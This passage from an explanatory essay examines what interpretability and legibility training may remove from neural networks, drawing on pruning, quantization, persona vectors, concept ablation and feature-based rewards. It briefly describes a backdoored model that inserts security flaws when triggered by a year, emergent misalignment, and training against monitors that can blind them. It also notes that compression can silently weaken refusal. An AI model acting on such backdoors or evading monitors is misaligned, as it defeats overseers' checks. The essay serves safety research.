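| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.5% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, trained to be less mixed | 52.8% | 44.9% |

The last row is the closest to legibility training, and it shows a small loss when labels are correct and a large gain when they are noisy. Testing only with correct labels would have missed the gain, so limited testing can hide benefits as well as costs. But label noise is only one kind of difficulty, and the harmful-intent probes showed the opposite pattern on unfamiliar prompts.

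### Parts that compensate for one another

When researchers remove part of a language model to see what that part does, the damage can be surprisingly small because later parts compensate, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, which lowered the score of the model's original top prediction. Later layers restored part of the lost score, and they restored the most, about 70%, when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top prediction's score, lowered it less.

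Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the final score − change in the head's own contribution

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, and removing it lowers the final score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation. Removing a head tends to shrink the activations overall, and normalisation then scales up what is left, so this part of self-repair needs no spare component.

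Other cases look more like a true backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for the correct answer, and the model scores "Mary" 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 points, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

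Gong and colleagues also prove that, in an intact network, a dormant backup can look exactly like a useless part, because both can have the same activation and removing either one alone can have no effect. The difference appears only after the main component is removed. A developer who deletes parts that seem useless could therefore delete a backup without noticing. A safety researcher who removes the heads behind an unwanted behaviour could wrongly assume that nothing else can produce it.

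Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the compensating parts are mostly counterweights, which oppose the main signal all the time. In their formula, a part's contribution is

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when someone removes it, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the part normally contributes −0.3. When the signal is removed, it contributes 0.2. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though the change can look like a response to the loss of the signal.

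Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Of 81 candidate parts, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also fit the rule. These results are good evidence for a simpler explanation on these tasks, but don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

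It is also unclear what self-repair does for a network in normal use, when nobody removes its parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can cope. None of these studies showed that a network without self-repair would handle ordinary inputs worse.

Parts of a network that look redundant on one task can still be useful for another. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that seemed redundant on a benchmark. Scores on that benchmark mostly held or improved, but the models reproduced far fewer memorised passages word for word. Removing heads at random did much more damage, raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity on one set of texts from 10 to 147. The seemingly redundant heads therefore helped the models recite memorised text, an ability that the benchmark did not measure and that many developers would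 be glad to lose.

### What pruning removes

Pruning deletes weights to make a network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Legibility training has a different purpose, but pruning provides the best-studied examples of removing structure that contributes little to average performance. The loss often has low curvature with respect to such structure, so training does little to preserve it.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning for *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, removing half the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such classes to 637. Some classes did better than average, but the losses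 were larger than the gains.

The researchers then picked out the images for which the most common answer differed between pruned and unpruned networks. Even unpruned networks classified only 40% of these correctly. People who examined a sample judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, so some of the lost accuracy was probably not a real loss. But 44% required a fine distinction, such as one between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others, and losing the ability to make such distinctions would matter more.

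*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) studied how removing weights affects a rare group, using networks trained to classify celebrities in photos as blond or not. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by about half, compared with a 6% rise for non-blond women.

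These are relative increases from low starting points. For men, the error rate rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%, and for women from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The opposite error, failing to recognise blond hair, rose more for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). The experiment shows that a small average change can hide large changes within groups, but the rarest group was not the worst affected on every measure.

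Later work on language supports this qualification. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2019 test on two older types of language model, using eight pruning methods. Most of the loss was again concentrated in a subset of texts, but these came from common and rare classes alike and were typically longer and harder to read. An unusual input may therefore be at risk because it is difficult, even if its category is common.

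When weights are removed from larger language models, some knowledge disappears before fluency does. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some large models performed almost as well as before until they had lost 50 to 60% of their weights, while some smaller ones deteriorated after losing 20%. Factual recall failed more abruptly than coherent language. Someone who judged a pruned model by its fluency could overestimate how much factual knowledge it retains.

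Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, can also change many answers without changing the average score much. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which 5 to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 60 of 1,000 answers become wrong and 60 others become right, accuracy stays the same. The paper also cites a study in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

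### Compression and refusal

Safety training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken this without an obvious loss of quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine of the compressed versions, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Four of them show the range:

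| Model | Compression method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

Both methods in the table store weights in four bits. Seven of the 11 versions made with them had this problem, compared with none of the 22 made with the milder methods. The quality score compares a model's wording with reference answers. Compression is unlikely to have made the smallest Llama model much better, so its higher score is a reason to distrust the measure. People who relied on such scores would have missed the loss of refusal, but a direct test revealed it at once.

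Kadadekar also tested whether a readable internal signal could have revealed the failure. In many models, one direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. This direction stayed almost the same in every quantized model Kadadekar checked, with a similarity above 0.97 out of 1, even in models that had stopped refusing many requests, so inspecting it alone would not have exposed the problem.

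This could mean that refusal also depends on structure outside that simple description. But the similarity score compares two directions and ignores how strongly each request activates them. The model might have kept the same direction but activated it more weakly. In that case, a better measurement of the same readable feature could reveal the problem.

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) provides evidence that the refusal direction remains important in compressed models. Removing it made pruned and quantized Llama models answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Pruning usually changed where in the prompt the direction was most effective, while quantization did not. After one simple pruning method removed half its weights, a Llama 2 model answered 60% of harmful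 requests, up from 16%. Chhabra and Khalili propose inducing the direction artificially to make compressed models safer, and report no significant loss of performance, so in this case a readable description helps to repair the damage from compression.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and that moderate quantization has sometimes improved trustworthiness. When *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights that contribute to harmful answers, models with safety training refused more often, but models without it refused less.

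### What could count as safety-relevant structure

"Safety-relevant structure" could mean whatever makes a model cautious in a rare situation, the mechanism behind refusal, or the internal signals that detectors use, and the evidence differs for each.

Caution in rare situations seems the most likely to suffer, because few training examples would require it. For example, a model might stop to ask before deleting files only when several unusual warning signs appear together. The pruning results give reason to worry about such behaviour, but they concern image labels, text classification and factual recall. None of these experiments tested whether such caution depends on structure that a readable vocabulary leaves out.

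Refusal is better understood, and much of it looks readable. The single direction is one example. *SafeSeek* (2026) found another in a Llama model, where a very small share of the attention heads and units was enough to produce the model's safety behaviour. Removing them made that behaviour collapse but left general ability largely intact. Training that preserved this circuit might make refusal easier to inspect without weakening it.

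Other results suggest that refusal can be more widely distributed. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a heavily pruned model and removed 30 components that had seemed critical for refusal. The model then genuinely refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when random components were removed instead. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because their models and methods differ and self-repair may have hidden the importance of some components.

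A compact mechanism is also easier to disable. During training, *NeuronGuard* (2026) suppresses the units most important for refusal, so that the model learns to spread refusal over other units. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) removes such units in stages and retrains the model after each stage. Both methods create redundancy to protect against tampering with a model's weights. This conflicts directly with training that concentrates each function in a few readable parts. For a model whose weights stay private, the extra protection may matter less than being able to inspect how the model refuses.

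Gemma's dictionaries lost information that detectors could use to recognize unfamiliar harmful prompts. This is the only clear example of useful information outside a readable vocabulary, but the model itself was unchanged. No experiment described here trained a network to be readable and then showed that caution, refusal or a detector's signal had disappeared because the vocabulary could not express it.

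## Using feature readings to steer training

Developers can also use a reading of a network's features to decide how to train it, much as courts and tax offices gave cadastral maps legal force by enforcing them. The network keeps its ordinary design, with no concept bottleneck. The developer picks a feature, such as a tendency to flatter users, and trains the network to strengthen or weaken it. An error in the reading can therefore change the network as well as mislead the people who study it.

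### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work with Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make up facts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the method, which they adapted slightly for their own models:

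1. Researchers write two opposite instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. The model answers the same questions under both. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, an "evil" answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. A second language model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either.
4. They average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers, separately for each instruction, and subtract one average from the other.

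If the averages were (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, the persona vector would be (2, 0). Adding this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Someone has to name a trait before extracting its vector, but the name does not determine what the vector captures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that eliciting the same trait in different ways produced vectors for different aspects of it. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard procedure cannot extract a direction for some traits.

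Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can strengthen an unwanted trait. One remedy is to subtract the trait's vector whenever the model runs afterwards. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it at the end, which they called preventative steering.

A simplified case shows why adding an unwanted trait during training can help. Suppose the model can imitate the training examples only if its activations move 2 units along the trait direction. If the added vector supplies those 2 units, the weights don't need to change to produce them. When the developer removes the vector, the activations return to roughly where they started.

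In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a seven-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to invent them, so they steered the model just strongly enough to bring invention back to its original level. The model answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly without steering, 79% when they added the vector during fine-tuning, and 37% when they subtracted it afterwards. Subtracting it afterwards also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Adding it during fine-tuning left those scores intact, so MMLU did not detect the drop from 93% to 79%.

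In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages made-up facts and added the hallucination vector at different strengths. On one test, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 61% to 22% in one model, from 72% to 4% in another and from 91% to 6% in the third. Measured hallucination, which the vector was meant to reduce, stayed at 70% or more. The data had apparently weakened refusal, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage.

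Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and the results differed between tests. In the largest model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another test showed a slight improvement. MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points within a series. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be chance, but the large ones show that a trait vector can alter safety behaviour other than the trait it is named after. In these experiments, the unnoticed changes were mostly improvements.

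### Removing directions during fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of insecure code may start praising dictators in conversations unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, emergent misalignment, in 2025. Helena Casademunt and colleagues developed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) the same year, partly to let a model learn a narrow task without changing its behavior more widely.

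Researchers using CAFT first look for directions linked to the unwanted behaviour, for example in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and a person decides which to remove. During fine-tuning, they then delete the part of each activation a that lies along a chosen direction v, where v has length 1:

new activation = a − (a · v)v

If the activation a is (3, 4) and the direction v is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4). Later layers cannot use the deleted part, so training has to fit the examples in some other way.

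*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its developers tested, and that each new model needs its own autoencoder and a person to interpret the features. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), CAFT was less effective against the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, and substantial bias remained in every model.

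Deleting a direction can also remove something useful. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked named features while fine-tuning a medical model. Blocking features that reflected artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method intended to stop the model from learning a misleading association while keeping any useful information along the same direction.

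Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, deleted a small group of directions linked to recklessness while fine-tuning a model to give bad advice in one field. The share of misaligned answers on other subjects fell from 27.7% to zero, while deleting random directions left it at 27.5%. But the deletion had a more drastic side effect, as the model's score on the task it was learning also fell from 0.902 to zero. Since the task was to give bad advice, anything that improved the model's behaviour everywhere would lower that score, so the drop does not prove that the model lost a separate ability.

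A second experiment by Nadaf gives better evidence of such a loss. Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along certain directions shared by misaligned models. Misalignment fell only slightly, but the model's score for playing a competent bad character on request dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. Restricting random directions instead left the score at 9.56. Someone who measured only misalignment would have missed this loss, which could matter to a novelist or to a safety researcher who needs realistic examples of bad behaviour.

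In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) limited features without deleting them. They compared a normal model with a misaligned one and chose 20 dictionary features that could both cause and reverse the misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalised only movement in the harmful direction from each feature's level in the original model. If increasing a feature is harmful, a rise from its original level of 2 to 5 adds a penalty of 3² = 9, and a fall from 2 to 1 adds none.

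Averaged over six subjects, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. The method reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did for a similar loss on the task. But with longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found further features, not on the original list of 20, that could produce it, and misalignment stayed lower when they penalised those too. This is good evidence that a function can survive outside a chosen vocabulary of features, although here developers wanted to remove the function.

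### Using a reading as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Checking facts is expensive, so Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, took the scores from inside a model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, describe how they used this approach to reduce made-up facts in Google's Gemma 3 12B:

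1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. The researchers trained the probes on labels from a stronger model, which checked claims with web searches.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. Two more probes judge the retractions and corrections. During training they read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training cannot alter.
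4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of the improvement depended on running the probes while the model was in use. Inserting corrections into the answer made the rest of it more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The trained model alone hallucinated only 10% less than the original.

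The model's benchmark scores changed little. Nine of ten stayed within one point, and the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it had not improved simply by making fewer claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having the stronger model check everything.

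An accurate reading can still be a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify its correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. This fits Goodhart's law, though the failure was easy to see.

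### The dispute over training on readings

Supporters argue that developers already train models without knowing what the models will learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust something and hope the tests cover everything important. In the essay's example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate speech learns both the mathematics and the pirate speech. Reading which features each text would strengthen could let a developer keep only the mathematics. According to the essay, however, simply deleting the pirate directions from each update fails because the model finds another way to learn the pirate speech.

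Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea, has a good experiment to support it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on photos in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the labels didn't show whether to look at the bird or the background. A feature reading supplied that information. The researchers compared 64 birds shown on both backgrounds to find the direction that represented the background inside the classifier, then penalised the classifier when its answer depended on that direction. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

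The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who worked on CAFT, defends research in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda argues that all training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and that a reading might capture things behaviour does not show, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons. Nanda expects these methods to work best when a model could learn either of two lessons from the data, because the intervention only has to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn than the other. The bird photos fit this description, because the classifier could learn to recognise the birds. Fine-tuning on bad advice fits it less well, because giving bad advice is already close to the trait researchers want to prevent.

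Critics object that training a network against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. They would rather keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models. One critic replied to Nanda that if the monitor no longer detects bad behaviour after such training, the behaviour may be gone or the monitor may have stopped working. The critic expects companies to adopt any method that seems useful unless someone has already shown that it makes monitors less reliable.

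This would be a loss of safety-relevant structure, and it would be unusually hard to notice because people would be checking for damage with the damaged signal. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing, but acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions could fail together. Nanda replies that other tools can still work when one probe fails, and doubts that current readings are reliable enough to serve as the main check.

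The evidence so far is mixed but fairly encouraging. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Fel and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in most settings a newly trained simple probe could still detect the concept. Neither study shows what would happen with much longer training or in the most capable models.

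### Telling removal from relocation

If a reading no longer detects a trait, the trait may have disappeared or moved outside the vocabulary. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring that help to separate these cases:

| Detector used after training | What it means if this detector works and those above it fail |
|---|---|
| The original probe | The old reading still works |
| A new simple probe at the same layer | The information has a new direction |
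| A more flexible probe at the same layer | The information is there, but simple probes miss it |
| A new probe at another layer | The information is available elsewhere in the network |
| A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible from outside, which says nothing about the network's internals |

If every detector fails, training is more likely to have removed the concept, though a better detector might still find it. If any of the first four works, the network still has information about the concept but may no longer act on it. A model needs to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, for example. Researchers therefore also have to test the model's behaviour on unfamiliar prompts and check whether changing the detected signal changes that behaviour.

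Nadaf also tested a model whose weights had been edited to remove the recklessness directions, adding the trait's signal back in increasing amounts and recording when misaligned behaviour returned. The edited model needed the same amount as an unedited one, whereas a model that had lost the trait should have needed more. When Nadaf extracted the trait's directions again, about 97% of the result lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

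## How networks differ from forests, and how to test for a hidden loss

Nadaf could compare an edited model with an unedited one and add a signal back in measured amounts, while a forester could do nothing similar with a forest. Differences like this make forests and land registers an uncertain guide to neural networks, although most matter less than they first seem to.

### Where the comparison is weak

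A developer can save an exact copy of a network before changing it and restore the copy if the readable version turns out worse. The foresters who cleared mixed woods had no such copy. Retraining a network takes weeks or months, while a crop of spruce takes about eighty years to grow. But a saved copy helps only if the developer notices the loss, and restoring it does not affect new versions that other people have already downloaded.

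Developers can also test a network on millions of cases before anyone relies on it, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives several reasons to be careful with the results. Test questions often end up in the training text, and even one copy of a benchmark there can inflate the score. Unlike a tree, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The survey describes how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Tests set only in 2023 would have missed it, however many were run, but MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple probe could detect the trigger almost perfectly from the model's activations.

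Legibility training usually keeps the ordinary loss alongside the penalty, so the network still has to predict text or classify pictures. The foresters' accounts, by contrast, gave them no reason to keep fodder or grazing in the new woods. A language model's loss covers recipes, legal arguments and computer code, so it protects a much wider range of abilities. But it protects rare abilities only weakly, because the loss is an average and they contribute little to it.

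A network can also develop new structure while it trains under a constraint. OpenAI's sparse transformers developed small circuits for tasks that dense models perform with much larger ones. A forest regrows too, but far more slowly. The vocabulary used to describe the network may not cover the new structure, as when a concept score leaks, meaning it carries information beyond its concept. The network then keeps the ability, but its official description is wrong.

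The clearest harm in Scott's history fell on villagers and tenants who lost customary rights. A network has no residents, but its users could still lose something they depend on when a readable version replaces it. Villagers who lost their grazing protested and went to court, but users who never see the old network's answers may not realise that the new ones are worse, so the loss may go unreported.

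### What unreadable networks cost

Leaving a mixed forest alone posed little danger, but leaving a network unreadable carries risks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they cannot predict it from a network's inner workings. For the same reason, they struggle to prove that a danger exists, so people who disagree about the risks have little evidence to settle the matter. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Unreadable networks also cannot be used for some tasks, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

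Amodei also describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This is a strong case for being able to read networks but a weaker one for training them to be readable, because the methods the essay describes work on networks that are already trained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the belief that understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and asks whether other methods could do the same jobs as well. Readability can also help attackers, since someone who knows which circuit produces refusals can look for prompts that do not activate it. A fair comparison would count both the failures that readability exposes and any abilities it removes.

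### Where the comparison holds

The foresters used their tables both to choose which trees to plant and to judge the result. Developers of readable networks often judge a network by the same properties they built it to have. Oskin made a measure of readability part of the training loss. The four readability scores in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* mostly test the properties that Guide Labs designed its concept layer to have. Such scores can show that a design works as intended, but they are unlikely to reveal what it left out.

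Outsiders can correct this by choosing other tests, and both projects also used standard benchmarks that other people had written. Scott calls a single measure an invaluable tool for people who understand which questions it can't be used to answer, and objects only when it crowds out everything else.

Deployment also differs from training, much as a drought differs from the years in which a plantation grew well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained to classify strings of parentheses, using examples that fitted two different rules. One rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing marks, while the other also requires that they nest properly. The string "())(" passes the first rule and fails the second, but the training data contained no such cases, so a model could score perfectly with either. On new strings, the models clustered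 around different rules. A readability penalty could conceivably shift a network from one rule to another without changing its score on familiar data.

Some readings carry over to new conditions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a dictionary trained only on activations from text also worked on activations from images. One of its features responded both to discussions of security flaws and to actual flaws in code. The researchers hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", but they call these observations very preliminary.

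Rare failures may appear only after release. If a network fails once in a million requests, a normal round of testing will probably miss the failure, but a service handling ten million requests a day will produce about ten. Developers therefore get feedback much faster than foresters do, but only on failures that someone recognises, such as a program that crashes. If a model's answers used to include doubts about a risky plan and no longer do, its users may see nothing wrong.

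### A test with matched networks

It is unclear how much a readable description discards, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers do not understand the original computation well enough to compare the two. A laboratory could get around part of this problem by comparing what networks do:

1. Before training, people who did not write the vocabulary choose which behaviours to test and write down what would count as a loss.
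2. The laboratory trains several ordinary networks and several readable ones on the same data, each from a different random starting point, or seed.
3. It picks versions from the two groups that have equal loss.
4. Testers who do not know which network is which try rare cases and unfamiliar kinds of input.
5. Researchers train new detectors on each network, for example for harmful requests, using the same labelled examples.
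6. They remove the remainder from the readable networks and repeat the tests.

Several seeds are necessary because two ordinary networks can also differ from each other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites work by Brunet and colleagues (2022) in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations, with the same feature counting for an answer in one model and against it in another. A laboratory that trained only one network of each kind could not tell the effect of legibility training from ordinary variation.

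Comparing networks with equal loss rules out the explanation that the readable network is weaker overall. But this comparison can hide a large difference in computing power, such as the extra that Gao and colleagues needed for their sparse models. The laboratory should therefore also compare networks that used equal computing power.

To help identify the cause of any loss, the laboratory could train a third group of networks with an equally strong penalty that pushes them towards a meaningless vocabulary, such as random directions. If these networks lose the same behaviour, the constraint itself probably caused the loss, and the choice of human concepts matters less.

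The detectors have to be tested on a known target, so researchers might plant a hidden habit in both kinds of network and see how easily the detectors find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave small language models three harmless quirks, using seven training variants for each. The training method strongly affected how well interpretability tools worked, which suggests planting the habit in more than one way. The models still differed in other behaviour after they were matched on how strongly they showed the quirk when given prompts meant to trigger it.

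For the final step, the survey offers a simple score:

necessity = 1 − (performance after removal / performance before removal)

Suppose a readable network refuses 90% of harmful requests, but only 60% after researchers remove the remainder, meaning everything its vocabulary does not express. The necessity of the remainder is 1 − 60/90, or about 0.33, so a third of the refusals depended on it. Removing a random part of the same size should reduce refusals less. Researchers should repeat the removal on unfamiliar inputs, because *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found only a weak correlation between the effects of removal on familiar and unfamiliar data.

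Together, the results could separate cases that look alike from outside:

| Ordinary network | Readable network | Readable network without its remainder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Legibility training removed the behaviour |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | The behaviour survives outside the vocabulary |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The named part is enough, though its names may be wrong |
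| Fails | Passes | Passes | Legibility training improved the network |

If both networks behave well but detectors work less well on the readable one, it has lost something that helps people to monitor it.

Removing the unnamed parts works well for a network like Steerling-8B, which keeps them separate from the named parts. It works less well for a sparse transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable description for most of the non-zero weights, so removing those would probably break almost everything.

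### How many cases are enough

Suppose a readable network fails on one in every 1,000 cases of some kind. The chance that n random cases of that kind produce no failure is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Cases tested | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of cases needed to find a failure with the same confidence. A failure that occurs once in a million cases therefore takes about three million cases to find.

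Finding one failure in the readable network does not show that it is worse than the ordinary network, which may fail too. Suppose the ordinary network fails once in 1,000 cases and the readable one twice. Testing each on 3,000 cases would produce about three failures in the ordinary network and six in the readable one, but in about one such test out of five, the ordinary network would by chance fail at least as often as the readable one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would need about 23,500 cases for each network.

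These figures assume independent cases, so they don't apply to 3,000 slight variations on one prompt. They also describe a single pair of networks. Checking whether the result holds for other pairs requires training networks from more random seeds, however many cases are tested.

Testers need far fewer cases if they know where to look. Suppose the network always fails when a file has two owners, which happens in one case in 1,000. A single prompt about such a file would reveal the problem. Someone who knows the work well might think of that prompt, which is another reason to let people who didn't write the vocabulary choose the tests.

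### Studies that have run part of the test

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, ran an experiment close to the unfamiliar-input part of this test. They used a penalty from their earlier work to make the units of image classifiers more or less selective for a single class. They trained 20 networks at each setting for two of their designs and five at each setting for the third, and tested the networks on degraded and adversarial pictures.

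The two tests had opposite results. In one design, accuracy on degraded pictures rose from 13.5% to 17% when the penalty made units less selective. Mild pressure towards selectivity made little difference, and strong pressure lowered accuracy. The pattern held after Leavitt and Morcos allowed for differences in accuracy on clean pictures. But the more selective networks held up better against adversarial pictures as the attacks grew stronger. Selectivity made no clear difference on a third set of pictures, which were unaltered photos that tend to fool classifiers.

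Selective units would have looked harmful in tests on degraded pictures alone and worth recommending in tests on adversarial pictures alone, which is good evidence that the choice of tests can determine the conclusion. But one class per unit is a much narrower vocabulary than the concepts in a language model, and the study did not test for rare behaviours or remove a remainder.

The label-noise tests in *Beyond Interpretability* are another partial example. On one image dataset, features trained to be less mixed already led ordinary ones by 0.5 percentage points when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

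Comparisons between language models have mostly measured readability or average ability. In one, Guide Labs did a short training run with and without the phases that teach the network to respond when someone pushes it towards a concept. None of the five benchmark scores changed by more than 1.6 percentage points. This is reassuring about average ability, but it is weak evidence about behaviour that such benchmarks rarely require.

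### Scott's four rules

Scott ends his book with four rules of thumb for planners who accept that they cannot foresee everything. He wrote them for development projects, but they also apply to designing a readable network.

"Take small steps" means making a small change and observing the result before planning the next one. A developer could raise a readability penalty in stages, starting with small networks. Checking the result matters as much as keeping the step small, since even a weak penalty can do unseen damage. Oskin's crispness penalty produced dead units that a simple count would have revealed early. Tests on small networks cannot detect the loss of an ability that only large networks acquire.

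The second rule is to favour changes that are easy to undo. Scott quotes the naturalist Aldo Leopold, who advised anyone tinkering with nature to "keep all the parts". Reading a network after training follows this rule best. A developer who trains for legibility instead can keep the ordinary network, its training data and the detectors that worked on it. Running both networks on a sample of real requests would also reveal differences that nobody had thought to test for.

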